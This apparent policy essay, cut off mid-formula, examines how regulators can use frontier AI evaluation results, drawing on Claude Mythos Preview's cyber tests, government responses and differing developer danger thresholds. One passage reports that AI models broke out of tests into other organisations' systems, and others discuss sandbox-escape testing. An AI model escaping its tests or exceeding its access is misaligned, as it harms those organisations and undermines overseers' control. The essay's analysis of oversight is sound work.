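Forecasting has a limited and mixed track record. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anyone who had set a safety margin by extending the trend would have had much less time than planned. A regulator can learn from such misses and widen the margin, but only after they happen.

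Some alarming results have also become harder to interpret. Explaining the third version of its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) conceded that evaluation science could not yet establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could not show that they were unnecessary. A government could do the same with measures that impose little burden, but it would find it harder to justify blocking a release on evidence that the developer itself considers ambiguous.

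### Why a score for the model is not a measure of harm

Narayanan and Kapoor made a different objection in their March 2024 newsletter essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Their clearest example is phishing. A phishing email tells someone to click on a link before a deadline, as many ordinary work emails do. Only the page behind the link is malicious, and the model that writes the email never sees that page. A model that refused every possible phishing email would have to refuse to write emails.

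They make a similar point about biological weapons. Information about pathogens is already on the internet, and the difficult steps are getting materials, growing cultures without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. A test of what the model knows therefore covers a part of the process that may not have been an obstacle.

The success rate of a cyberattack can depend heavily on how many machines are out of date. Suppose that GPT-6.2 Astra's 53.5% success rate on recent Chrome flaws carried over to real machines that had not been updated. In an organisation where 30% of machines were out of date, an attack on a random machine would succeed about 16% of the time. Where only 2% were out of date, it would succeed about 1% of the time. This difference in updating changes the success rate by a factor of 15, whereas the improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra changes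 it by a factor of 1.7.

Mythos Preview's real-world results have varied. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, but in curl, an already heavily audited code library, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI found that reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations were 262% above the 2025 baseline in May, after some of them had gained access to the model. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, which may explain part of the increase. Benchmarks also differ in how well protected their targets are. ExploitGym switches off standard security protections, while ExploitBench leaves them on.

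Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger than Barnett and Thiergart's in that it applies to high scores as well as low ones. It implies that a score cannot be treated as a measure of harm, which rules out any trigger that ignores who can get the model and what they could attack. Scores can still be useful, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend tests as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders can prepare. They also apply the argument mainly to misuse, and even there they allow exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

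Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule in either direction is unhelpful. That seems right, but it addresses safeguards more than measurement. A better reply on measurement is that a model's surroundings usually change slowly. If the number of outdated machines is about the same in November as in September, a higher score means more danger, even though nobody can say how much in deaths or dollars. Officials can also make their own estimate of the share of outdated machines.

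Since 2024, many models have also begun to carry out whole sequences of steps that an attacker once had to supply. Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. As models do more of the work, an attacker's skill matters less and the model's score becomes a better guide to the danger. But the danger still depends just as much on the victim's defences and, for biological weapons, on access to materials and a laboratory.

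### What the developer gains from the result

The developer usually decides which tests to run, how much effort to put into them, how to score the answers and how to describe the outcome. Stein-Perlman reviewed the 2025 reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that they mostly did not explain why their results indicated safety. DeepMind supported its verdict on biological weapons for Gemini 2.5 Pro with scores on six multiple-choice tests and gave no human scores for comparison. The companies also rarely disclosed what result would have changed their conclusions, and thezvi still makes this complaint about Mythos 5.2.

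The scoring method alone can greatly change a reported result. Anthropic once planned to count a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and later gave it a single attempt on AI research tasks. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would score 10% with one attempt and about 65% with ten. Both scores would be honest, but the lower one would make the model look less dangerous. DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

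Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a developer might prefer not to test its models too thoroughly. If testers find that a model gives out dangerous information, the company can train it to refuse. But if they build a powerful hacking system around the model and it works, there may be nothing to fix, and the company would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model useful to hackers.

Other critics think developers gain from sounding the alarm. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accuses Anthropic's leaders of repeating a "scare, hype, release" routine that began with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. Epoch AI checked the public evidence on Mythos Preview and concluded that the claims were not just hype. It found a large advance in exploiting known flaws, though a less clear advantage in finding new ones. So Marcus's suspicion was at most partly right about Mythos, but officials still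 cannot assume that every company is biased towards understating danger.

The direction of the bias determines what an official can learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would declare a harmless model safe 90% of the time and a dangerous one safe 70% of the time. An official who initially saw a 1% chance that the model was dangerous would lower that estimate to about 0.8% after a reassuring verdict and raise it to about 3% after an alarming one. By the break-even probabilities used earlier, only the alarming verdict would change a decision, because it would raise the estimate above the 2% needed to justify warning hospitals. If the company also liked publicity enough to raise the alarm over 30% of harmless models, the same share as for dangerous ones, neither verdict would change the official's estimate.

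The argument from incentives therefore most weakens the use of results as proof of safety. It can defeat the other uses only if the company would say the same thing whatever it found. Stein-Perlman comes close to believing this. He did not expect test results to affect companies' decisions much, and he could not really see how they would help governments either. OpenAI replaced a faulty variant of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's tests, which is some evidence against him, but outsiders ran those tests.

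The best reply is therefore to take some of the choices away from the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor want third parties to lead this kind of testing, but they warn that outside testers can have their own interests. They note that much of the early evidence on language models and biological weapons came from groups with the same few funders. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the testers' conflicts of interest, so readers often cannot check for them.

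## The case for using results to prepare and to ask questions

An official who distrusts a company's tests can still act on them if the action would do little damage should the tests be wrong. People who take this middle view would use a test score to decide which defenders to warn, which company to inspect first and what to ask, but not to license or ban a model. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a version of this view for misuse, since they recommend tests as an early warning to defenders. Most governments that responded to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 acted in line with this view.

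### Why weaker evidence is enough

The official in the earlier example needed a 10% chance of danger to block a release but only 0.1% to send a letter, because a mistaken block does more harm than an unnecessary letter. A developer that answers an unnecessary letter loses some staff time. A hospital that hurries to update its computers after a false alarm has mostly done work it should have done anyway. A regulator that wrongly blocks a model can lift the block later, but users will already have gone months without the model while competitors caught up.

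Blocking a model therefore costs more the longer officials take to discover a mistake, while the cost of a warning hardly depends on how long they take. Suppose that keeping a model off the market costs $500 million a month and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the model is dangerous. If officials can find out whether it is dangerous in two months, blocking it breaks even when the probability of danger is 10%. If they need six months, that probability rises to 30%.

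The answer to a question can also change the next decision. If the developer's raw results included a finding that is three times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, the official's estimate would rise from just under 4% to about 11%, and the official could justify a block.

Warnings and inspections also need different information from licensing. To license a model, a regulator has to know how much harm it would do, which depends on facts about attackers and victims that a score leaves out. To warn defenders, officials only need to know which kind of attack has become easier. To plan inspections, they need a rough ranking of developers, which can be right even when every score is too low. But some scores are further below the true level than others. A company that tests half-heartedly will look safer than one that tests thoroughly, so inspectors who followed only the scores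 would visit the most thorough company first. They should also treat a missing or weak test as a reason to visit.

Too many warnings would also do harm. Anthropic alone has announced four Mythos models since April, and banks warned about each one would soon stop treating the warnings as urgent.

### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its first for a model that it did not make generally available. The company announced at the same time that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. Anthropic described many of them as critical and said they affected every major operating system.

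The ordinary tests left the model little room to improve. It solved all 35 hacking puzzles that Anthropic used from the Cybench benchmark on each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws in open-source software, it succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

A test on the Firefox browser was more informative. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in an older version of Firefox and asked it to build a working attack from them, in 250 trials. The setup left out the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Opus 4.6 had built a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. Almost every successful trial used the same two bugs, even when the model started from a different crash.

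Mythos Preview kept arriving at the same two bugs, which supports giving defenders a head start. An attacker with a similar model will probably arrive at them too, and software makers can take away much of the attacker's advantage by fixing them. But Mythos Preview still succeeded with other bugs when Anthropic removed those two from the test.

Outside testers reported that the model had completed a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could, on its own, attack small company networks with weak security. It failed on a simulated industrial control system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. These failures are also useful to a bank or hospital, because they suggest that ordinary maintenance still works. The testers considered their results a lower bound because the model was still improving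 when it reached their computing limit.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners, which maintain important software, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity work. It monitored their use but did not block risky requests, so that defenders could study attacks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many competitors would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the independent developer Willison (2026) said the restriction sounded necessary.

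Anthropic's safety framework did not require any of this, as the company said in a footnote, and its overall conclusion was that catastrophic risks remained low. A law that only enforced the thresholds Anthropic had set in advance would have had no effect in April. This is a good argument for the middle view, because officials could use the finding even though it crossed none of them.

### What finance ministries, central banks and cyber agencies did

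US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest banks in Washington on 7 April, Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported three days later, citing unnamed sources. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. He said Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the bankers knew about the cyber risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

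Since the meeting took place on the day of publication, officials probably acted on what Anthropic had told them privately. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell shares this interpretation. Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out", whereas Anthropic presented the restriction as its own decision.

The Bank of Canada met with the country's major banks on 10 April to discuss Mythos. The Bank of England put the model on the agenda of its Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). The group brings large financial firms together with the Treasury, the financial regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that the group met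 on 22 April and declared the industry "prepared".

The British authorities sounded less confident three weeks later. In a joint statement, the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, the Bank of England and the Treasury warned that the latest models could already hack better, faster and more cheaply than a skilled practitioner. They told firms to repair flaws faster, manage the risks in their suppliers' software and be able to recover quickly from disruption. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) dates the statement to 15 May and reports that Anthropic had agreed, at the request of the Bank's governor, to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities.

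The European Union found it harder to prepare because it did not have the model. On 17 April, the Commission confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic (Reuters, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, 2026). It then tried for weeks to get access without success (The Parliament Magazine, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*), while OpenAI offered the Commission its own cyber model. Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May, but a source said that access would probably need the US government's approval (Bloomberg, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026, reprinted in the Miami Herald). Anthropic eventually offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, though the terms were still being negotiated (Agence Europe, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos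 model*).

European officials had the same published results as the Americans, but they had no way to check them or to use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. This made the warning less useful to them.

In a plan presented on 7 July, the European Commission promised guidance on how European organisations can get access to advanced models, a secure platform for testing them, and an EU capacity for model evaluation that should be working in 2027 (*Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

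### The US clearinghouse

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, those in charge are the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director, the NSA, and CISA, the federal agency that protects civilian networks. The clearinghouse is to scan software for vulnerabilities, verify reported ones, and coordinate repairs and patch distribution.

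Someone has to coordinate reports of software flaws because AI models can now find flaws faster than people can fix them. Many of the reports will be mistaken, as most of Mythos Preview's were in curl, so maintainers need help sorting them. Judging by the Firefox test, several organisations with the same model will probably report the same bugs. A clearinghouse can merge the duplicates, tell maintainers which flaw to fix first and keep the details private until a patch is ready.

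It can do all this without a capability score because it works from the flaws themselves. Scores would help officials decide how many people it needs and how soon. The same order directed agencies to develop benchmarks for models' cyber abilities, which could eventually provide that information.

### The Commission's requests for information

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step before a possible formal investigation. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that they were binding, despite being titled "Simple request for information".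 The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for breaches such as inadequate safeguards.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Office had asked how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor the models after release, both of which the AI Act requires. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. It asked how many there had been, which models had caused them and which of the incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI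 e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official answered that the Act does not apply during a test but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission may open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

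### Which responses came from the results

Several of these responses would have happened in some form without Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Response | What was already under way | What the Mythos results added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | US meeting with bank chiefs | Many of the bankers were in Washington for another meeting | The reason for the meeting |
| 22 April | UK resilience group's discussion | The group already existed | An item on its agenda |
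| 15 May | UK joint statement | The authorities' resilience rules, to which the statement added no new expectations | A reason to repeat them |
| 2 June | US clearinghouse | Voluntary testing agreements with some developers | Probably the clearinghouse itself, which The Next Web calls a direct response to Mythos |
| 7 July | EU action plan | The AI Act and several cybersecurity laws | Pressure for access and for European testing, though the Commission's announcement does not name Mythos |
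| 24 August | Commission's requests | The start date of its powers and regular contact with developers | Little, since the later questions came from the summer's incidents |

The case better supports using results to give warnings than to ask questions. If Mythos Preview had performed like Opus 4.6, Bessent and Powell would have had no reason to call in the bankers, so the result mattered to their decision. But the AI Office would probably have written to developers in August whatever Anthropic had reported in April. Its most specific questions came from incidents in which models did real damage during tests, which no capability score had revealed.

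### Whether preparation replaces restriction

Critics worry that officials who have warned the banks will think they have dealt with the model. Virkkunen told dpa in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. On that view, a government that believes the alarming result should stop the company, and advising everyone else to prepare leaves the possible victims to protect themselves from the company's product.

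The June order gives this worry some support. An earlier draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate models. Trump rejected it on 21 May, and the order he signed kept the clearinghouse, a preparation measure, but made the review voluntary and cut it to 30 days. But The Next Web attributes the change to companies' complaints about slower innovation and competition with China, and does not suggest that anyone thought the clearinghouse made a mandatory review unnecessary. The EU plan is open to a similar criticism. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that it offered mostly recommendations.

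Regulators who use results to prepare can still restrict a model later. The US government acted against Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order that provided for the clearinghouse. In Europe, the first requests led to more specific ones and may now lead to formal proceedings. Defenders also have to prepare in any case, because restricting one company's model protects people only until a competitor releases something similar.

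Using results to prepare works only where defenders can catch up in time. Suppose half of the hospitals still exposed to a software flaw install the fix each month. After six months, the shortest time in which Anthropic expected competitors to match Mythos Preview, fewer than 2% would still be exposed. If halving the number took three months, a quarter would still be exposed after six. In biology there may be no fix to install, and a warning to DNA-synthesis firms covers only one route to a weapon.

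In the Mythos case, preparation also depended on Anthropic's choice not to sell the model to everyone, which gave defenders a head start. Another company might have chosen differently. To get the same head start next time, a government could set a deadline when it issues its warning. If too few hospitals had installed the fix by then, the developer would have to keep its safeguards or access restrictions in place. Officials would still need to set a threshold in advance for how many hospitals is too few.

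## Whether there is an agreed line for danger

Before regulators can block a model, or even just warn hospitals, someone has to decide how much capability is too much. Governments have mostly left that decision to developers, who have made it in different ways, so there is no agreed line. The United States has its own line for cyberattacks, but it is classified.

### What three companies count as dangerous

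The table compares the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Quotation marks show the companies' own words, and the DeepMind column is a paraphrase. OpenAI's wording may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way.

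| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, lower line | "Significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices create known threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
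| Biology and chemistry, upper line | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind novel weapons | Critical: "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a regulated or novel biological threat without human help | None |
| Cyberattacks, lower line | None | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
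| Cyberattacks, upper line | None | Critical: working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or new attack strategies from a general goal | None |
| AI research, lower line | None | High: like giving each researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant" | Use of the model has substantially sped up AI progress |
| AI research, upper line | "Fully substitute" for all the company's researchers and engineers, or "double the rate of progress" | Critical: "fully automated AI R&D", or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

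None of the companies attaches a test score to a threshold, so words such as "significant" and "meaningful" are matters of judgment.

Those judgments also need a baseline against which to measure the model's help. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with 2021 tools, 20% with the best model already on sale and 24% with a new one. The new model makes success nearly five times as likely as 2021 tools do, but only a fifth more likely than the best model already on sale does. A fixed baseline in the past stops each company from pointing to its competitors' last release and concluding that its own model adds little.

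### One model on two sides of the line

The clearest mismatch is in cybersecurity, where Anthropic has no threshold. A model can reach OpenAI's High threshold by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. Claude Mythos Preview seems to meet that description, given the flaws it found and the Firefox attacks it built. If so, OpenAI's framework would have required safeguards before release. The same ability crossed no threshold in Anthropic's policy, and the company restricted the model by choice.

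A model that could use connected laboratory equipment to make a known, regulated pathogen from start to finish without human help would cross OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology. OpenAI's framework then calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The same model would cross only the lower of Anthropic's thresholds, because the upper one concerns novel weapons. Anthropic would have to keep its existing protections at least as strong as they are.

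Anthropic's line on AI research is lower than OpenAI's in one respect, because it is set at a doubling of the pace of progress rather than a fivefold increase. OpenAI's framework gives the step from its model o1 to o3 as an example of a model generation. It treats completing a generation in about 4 weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, as Critical if that pace lasts for several months. This implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If AI tripled that pace, a generation would take about seven weeks, which is well past Anthropic's line but short of OpenAI's. The same model could still reach Critical through OpenAI's other test, a "superhuman research-scientist agent".

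The two companies also measure pace somewhat differently. OpenAI counts weeks between generations, while Anthropic measures growth in "effective scaleup", which combines computing power with better algorithms. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9, or 81-fold, growth.

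Anthropic also counts a doubling that it only expects, which is how it could tell investors in November that its AI research threshold was met because of models it had not yet built. An official who compared that disclosure with OpenAI's silence might conclude that Anthropic was further ahead, even though the difference could come from one word in a definition.

DeepMind's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks refer to expected harm, which depends on the world as well as the model. If hospitals updated their software faster, a model could fall below DeepMind's cyberattack threshold without changing. OpenAI's High threshold mostly describes what the model can do, though it specifies "reasonably hardened" targets, a standard that also shifts over time.

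### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

A threshold guides a company only if something happens when a model crosses it. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if it was above one and the required safeguards were in place.

The rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 kept the idea of thresholds but weakened the link to action. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do whatever its competitors do, followed by recommendations for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

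Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

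An official can therefore no longer infer from "above the threshold" in an Anthropic document what the company will do next. But the company is now somewhat more honest, because it says openly that its conduct depends on its competitors, which was probably always true of every developer to some degree.

The rewrite also removed the threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. The new policy took effect two weeks later, and its remaining threshold for AI research is much higher. If a model crossed the old threshold, Anthropic had to argue that the model would not pursue harmful goals of its own. The new policy puts that argument under a separate heading, for AI systems with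 wide access in high-stakes settings.

This may be a better place for it, and Anthropic says earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be worth adding. But a government that had copied the old threshold into a regulation would have been enforcing one that Anthropic had dropped. Anthropic has since changed its wording twice more. In April it clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and in May it revised its threshold for novel weapons.

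Anthropic itself would prefer third parties, rather than companies, to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. It acknowledges in its policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

### What the laws define

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its outcome, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, uses the same figures for deaths and damage.

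OpenAI's framework uses a much higher threshold, defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but fall well below the harm that OpenAI's thresholds aim to prevent. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for dangers such as the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents.

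On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. It warns that the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the laws' thresholds for computing power. A regulator who sees "catastrophic" in a company document must first check which definition applies.

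An outcome definition is also hard to turn into a test score. Suppose an attack causes $2,000 of damage per computer, so it must disable 500,000 computers to reach $1 billion. If OpenAI's Chrome results carried over to real machines, an attacker using GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, would have to reach about 935,000 vulnerable computers. An attacker using GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in 31.5%, would have to reach about 1.6 million. Whether either figure is realistic depends on how many people have not updated their browsers and how fast the attack is noticed. An official would have no basis in the statute for choosing whether to draw the line between those two models, above both or below both.

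SB 53 requires large developers to publicly describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not set a common threshold.

A provider that signs the EU's Code of Practice sorts each systemic risk into tiers, usually according to what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The provider then sets the criteria for an acceptable risk, adds a safety margin and justifies its choices. European officials can question the justification. But providers could satisfy the Code with different sets of tiers, so the same model could be acceptable under one set and unacceptable under another.

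### The classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409, the June order that also provided for the clearinghouse, gives the government the job of drawing a line, but only for cyberattacks. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that federal agencies had until 1 August to build a classified process for measuring advanced cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other national security officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Developers' participation is voluntary.

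Officials met the deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Semafor also reported that officials had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. So two of the developers under assessment probably know more about the line for danger than congressional staff, state regulators or the European Commission.

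Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 2 September Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group was suing to enforce its request. The White House science office then released 132 pages, but nearly everything of substance was blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In September the group narrowed its request to a few items, including the framework itself, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme.

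The government refused even these. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Officials claimed three exemptions for it, which protect classified information, information kept secret by other laws, and internal deliberations or legal advice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November and noted that the administration had reached an agreement with the group in September.

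Another criticism, besides secrecy, is that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu raises this objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If the benchmark contains a mistake, no outside expert is in a position to catch it. Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or those MITRE runs, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and defence contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants the standards agency NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, who get early access to the strongest models.

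This proposal would separate the two jobs without publishing the benchmark, so it would be easier for a security agency to accept. But it would not help anyone outside the classified system learn where the line is.

The civilian testing centre in the Commerce Department could have supplied a public alternative, but it has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Former officials told the AP that the staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who put the June order into effect, is leaving, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, so a new official will take over the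 unpublished framework.

### The case for a fixed public line

A public line would give developers time to prepare their protections and let investors and customers judge whether a release is likely to go ahead. Under the US order, a developer can ask the government about its own model, but a hospital has nobody to ask whether a new model is dangerous enough to worry about.

A common line would also make companies comparable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, says the company makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. With a shared threshold, a company would know that its competitors had to stop at the same point. Anthropic lacked that assurance when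 it loosened its commitments in February. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported that OpenAI had argued in September for international standards with shared definitions of good evidence.

Public criteria also make favouritism easier to see. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that criteria known only to a few powerful people invite corruption and mistakes that openness could prevent. If the NSA Director left a well-connected company's model off the covered list, outsiders could not tell whether the reason was favouritism or an honest finding that the model was weaker. The damage is limited for now because the order is voluntary, but the secrecy would matter much more if Congress made the review mandatory.

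### The case against it

Scores go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute measures a model's cyber ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks the model can finish alone. In December 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling about every eight months, and it has since shortened that estimate. Over the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures took effect, the task time would grow nearly fivefold if it doubled every eight months, and about 23-fold if it doubled every four.

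In April 2025, OpenAI's framework stated that even the company's most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and its previous best model was already at High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. GPT-6.2 Astra followed eleven weeks later and did much better on the Chrome test. Both models are rated Critical, the highest tier, so the rating does not distinguish them.

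However, a line for danger can still be right after models cross it. If a model that can break into an ordinary hospital network is dangerous in 2026, it will still be dangerous in 2028 unless hospitals improve their security. Tests become outdated much faster than definitions of danger. Mythos Preview solved every puzzle that Anthropic used from the Cybench benchmark, so a government that had written a Cybench score into law would have had to amend the law. A law could instead describe the dangerous ability and let an agency replace the tests each year.

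The safety margin is harder to keep up to date. Anthropic's policy once required its tests to leave room for a sixfold increase in effective computing power. In October 2024, the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It relied on rough estimates.

Developers could also tailor their testing to a published threshold, but a company that knows the threshold but not the test questions still has to guess how its model will score.

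Publication could also help attackers. A columnist at Semafor argues that the framework's real use is to give the US government an early look at what models can do, including for its own offensive operations, and that this is worth keeping private. He also thinks critics overestimate how much there is to hide, since nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. Publishing the benchmark's tasks does seem risky, because they may contain flaws or techniques that are not public. The threshold would be less risky to publish, since OpenAI already publishes its models' success rates against Chrome, and learning that the NSA worries above a certain rate would tell attackers little more. The government could publish the kind of ability it tests and the threshold, and keep the tasks classified.

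### Whether one number could serve

OpenAI has suggested a way around ageing tests. It would define capability thresholds by perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the pieces that actually follow probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

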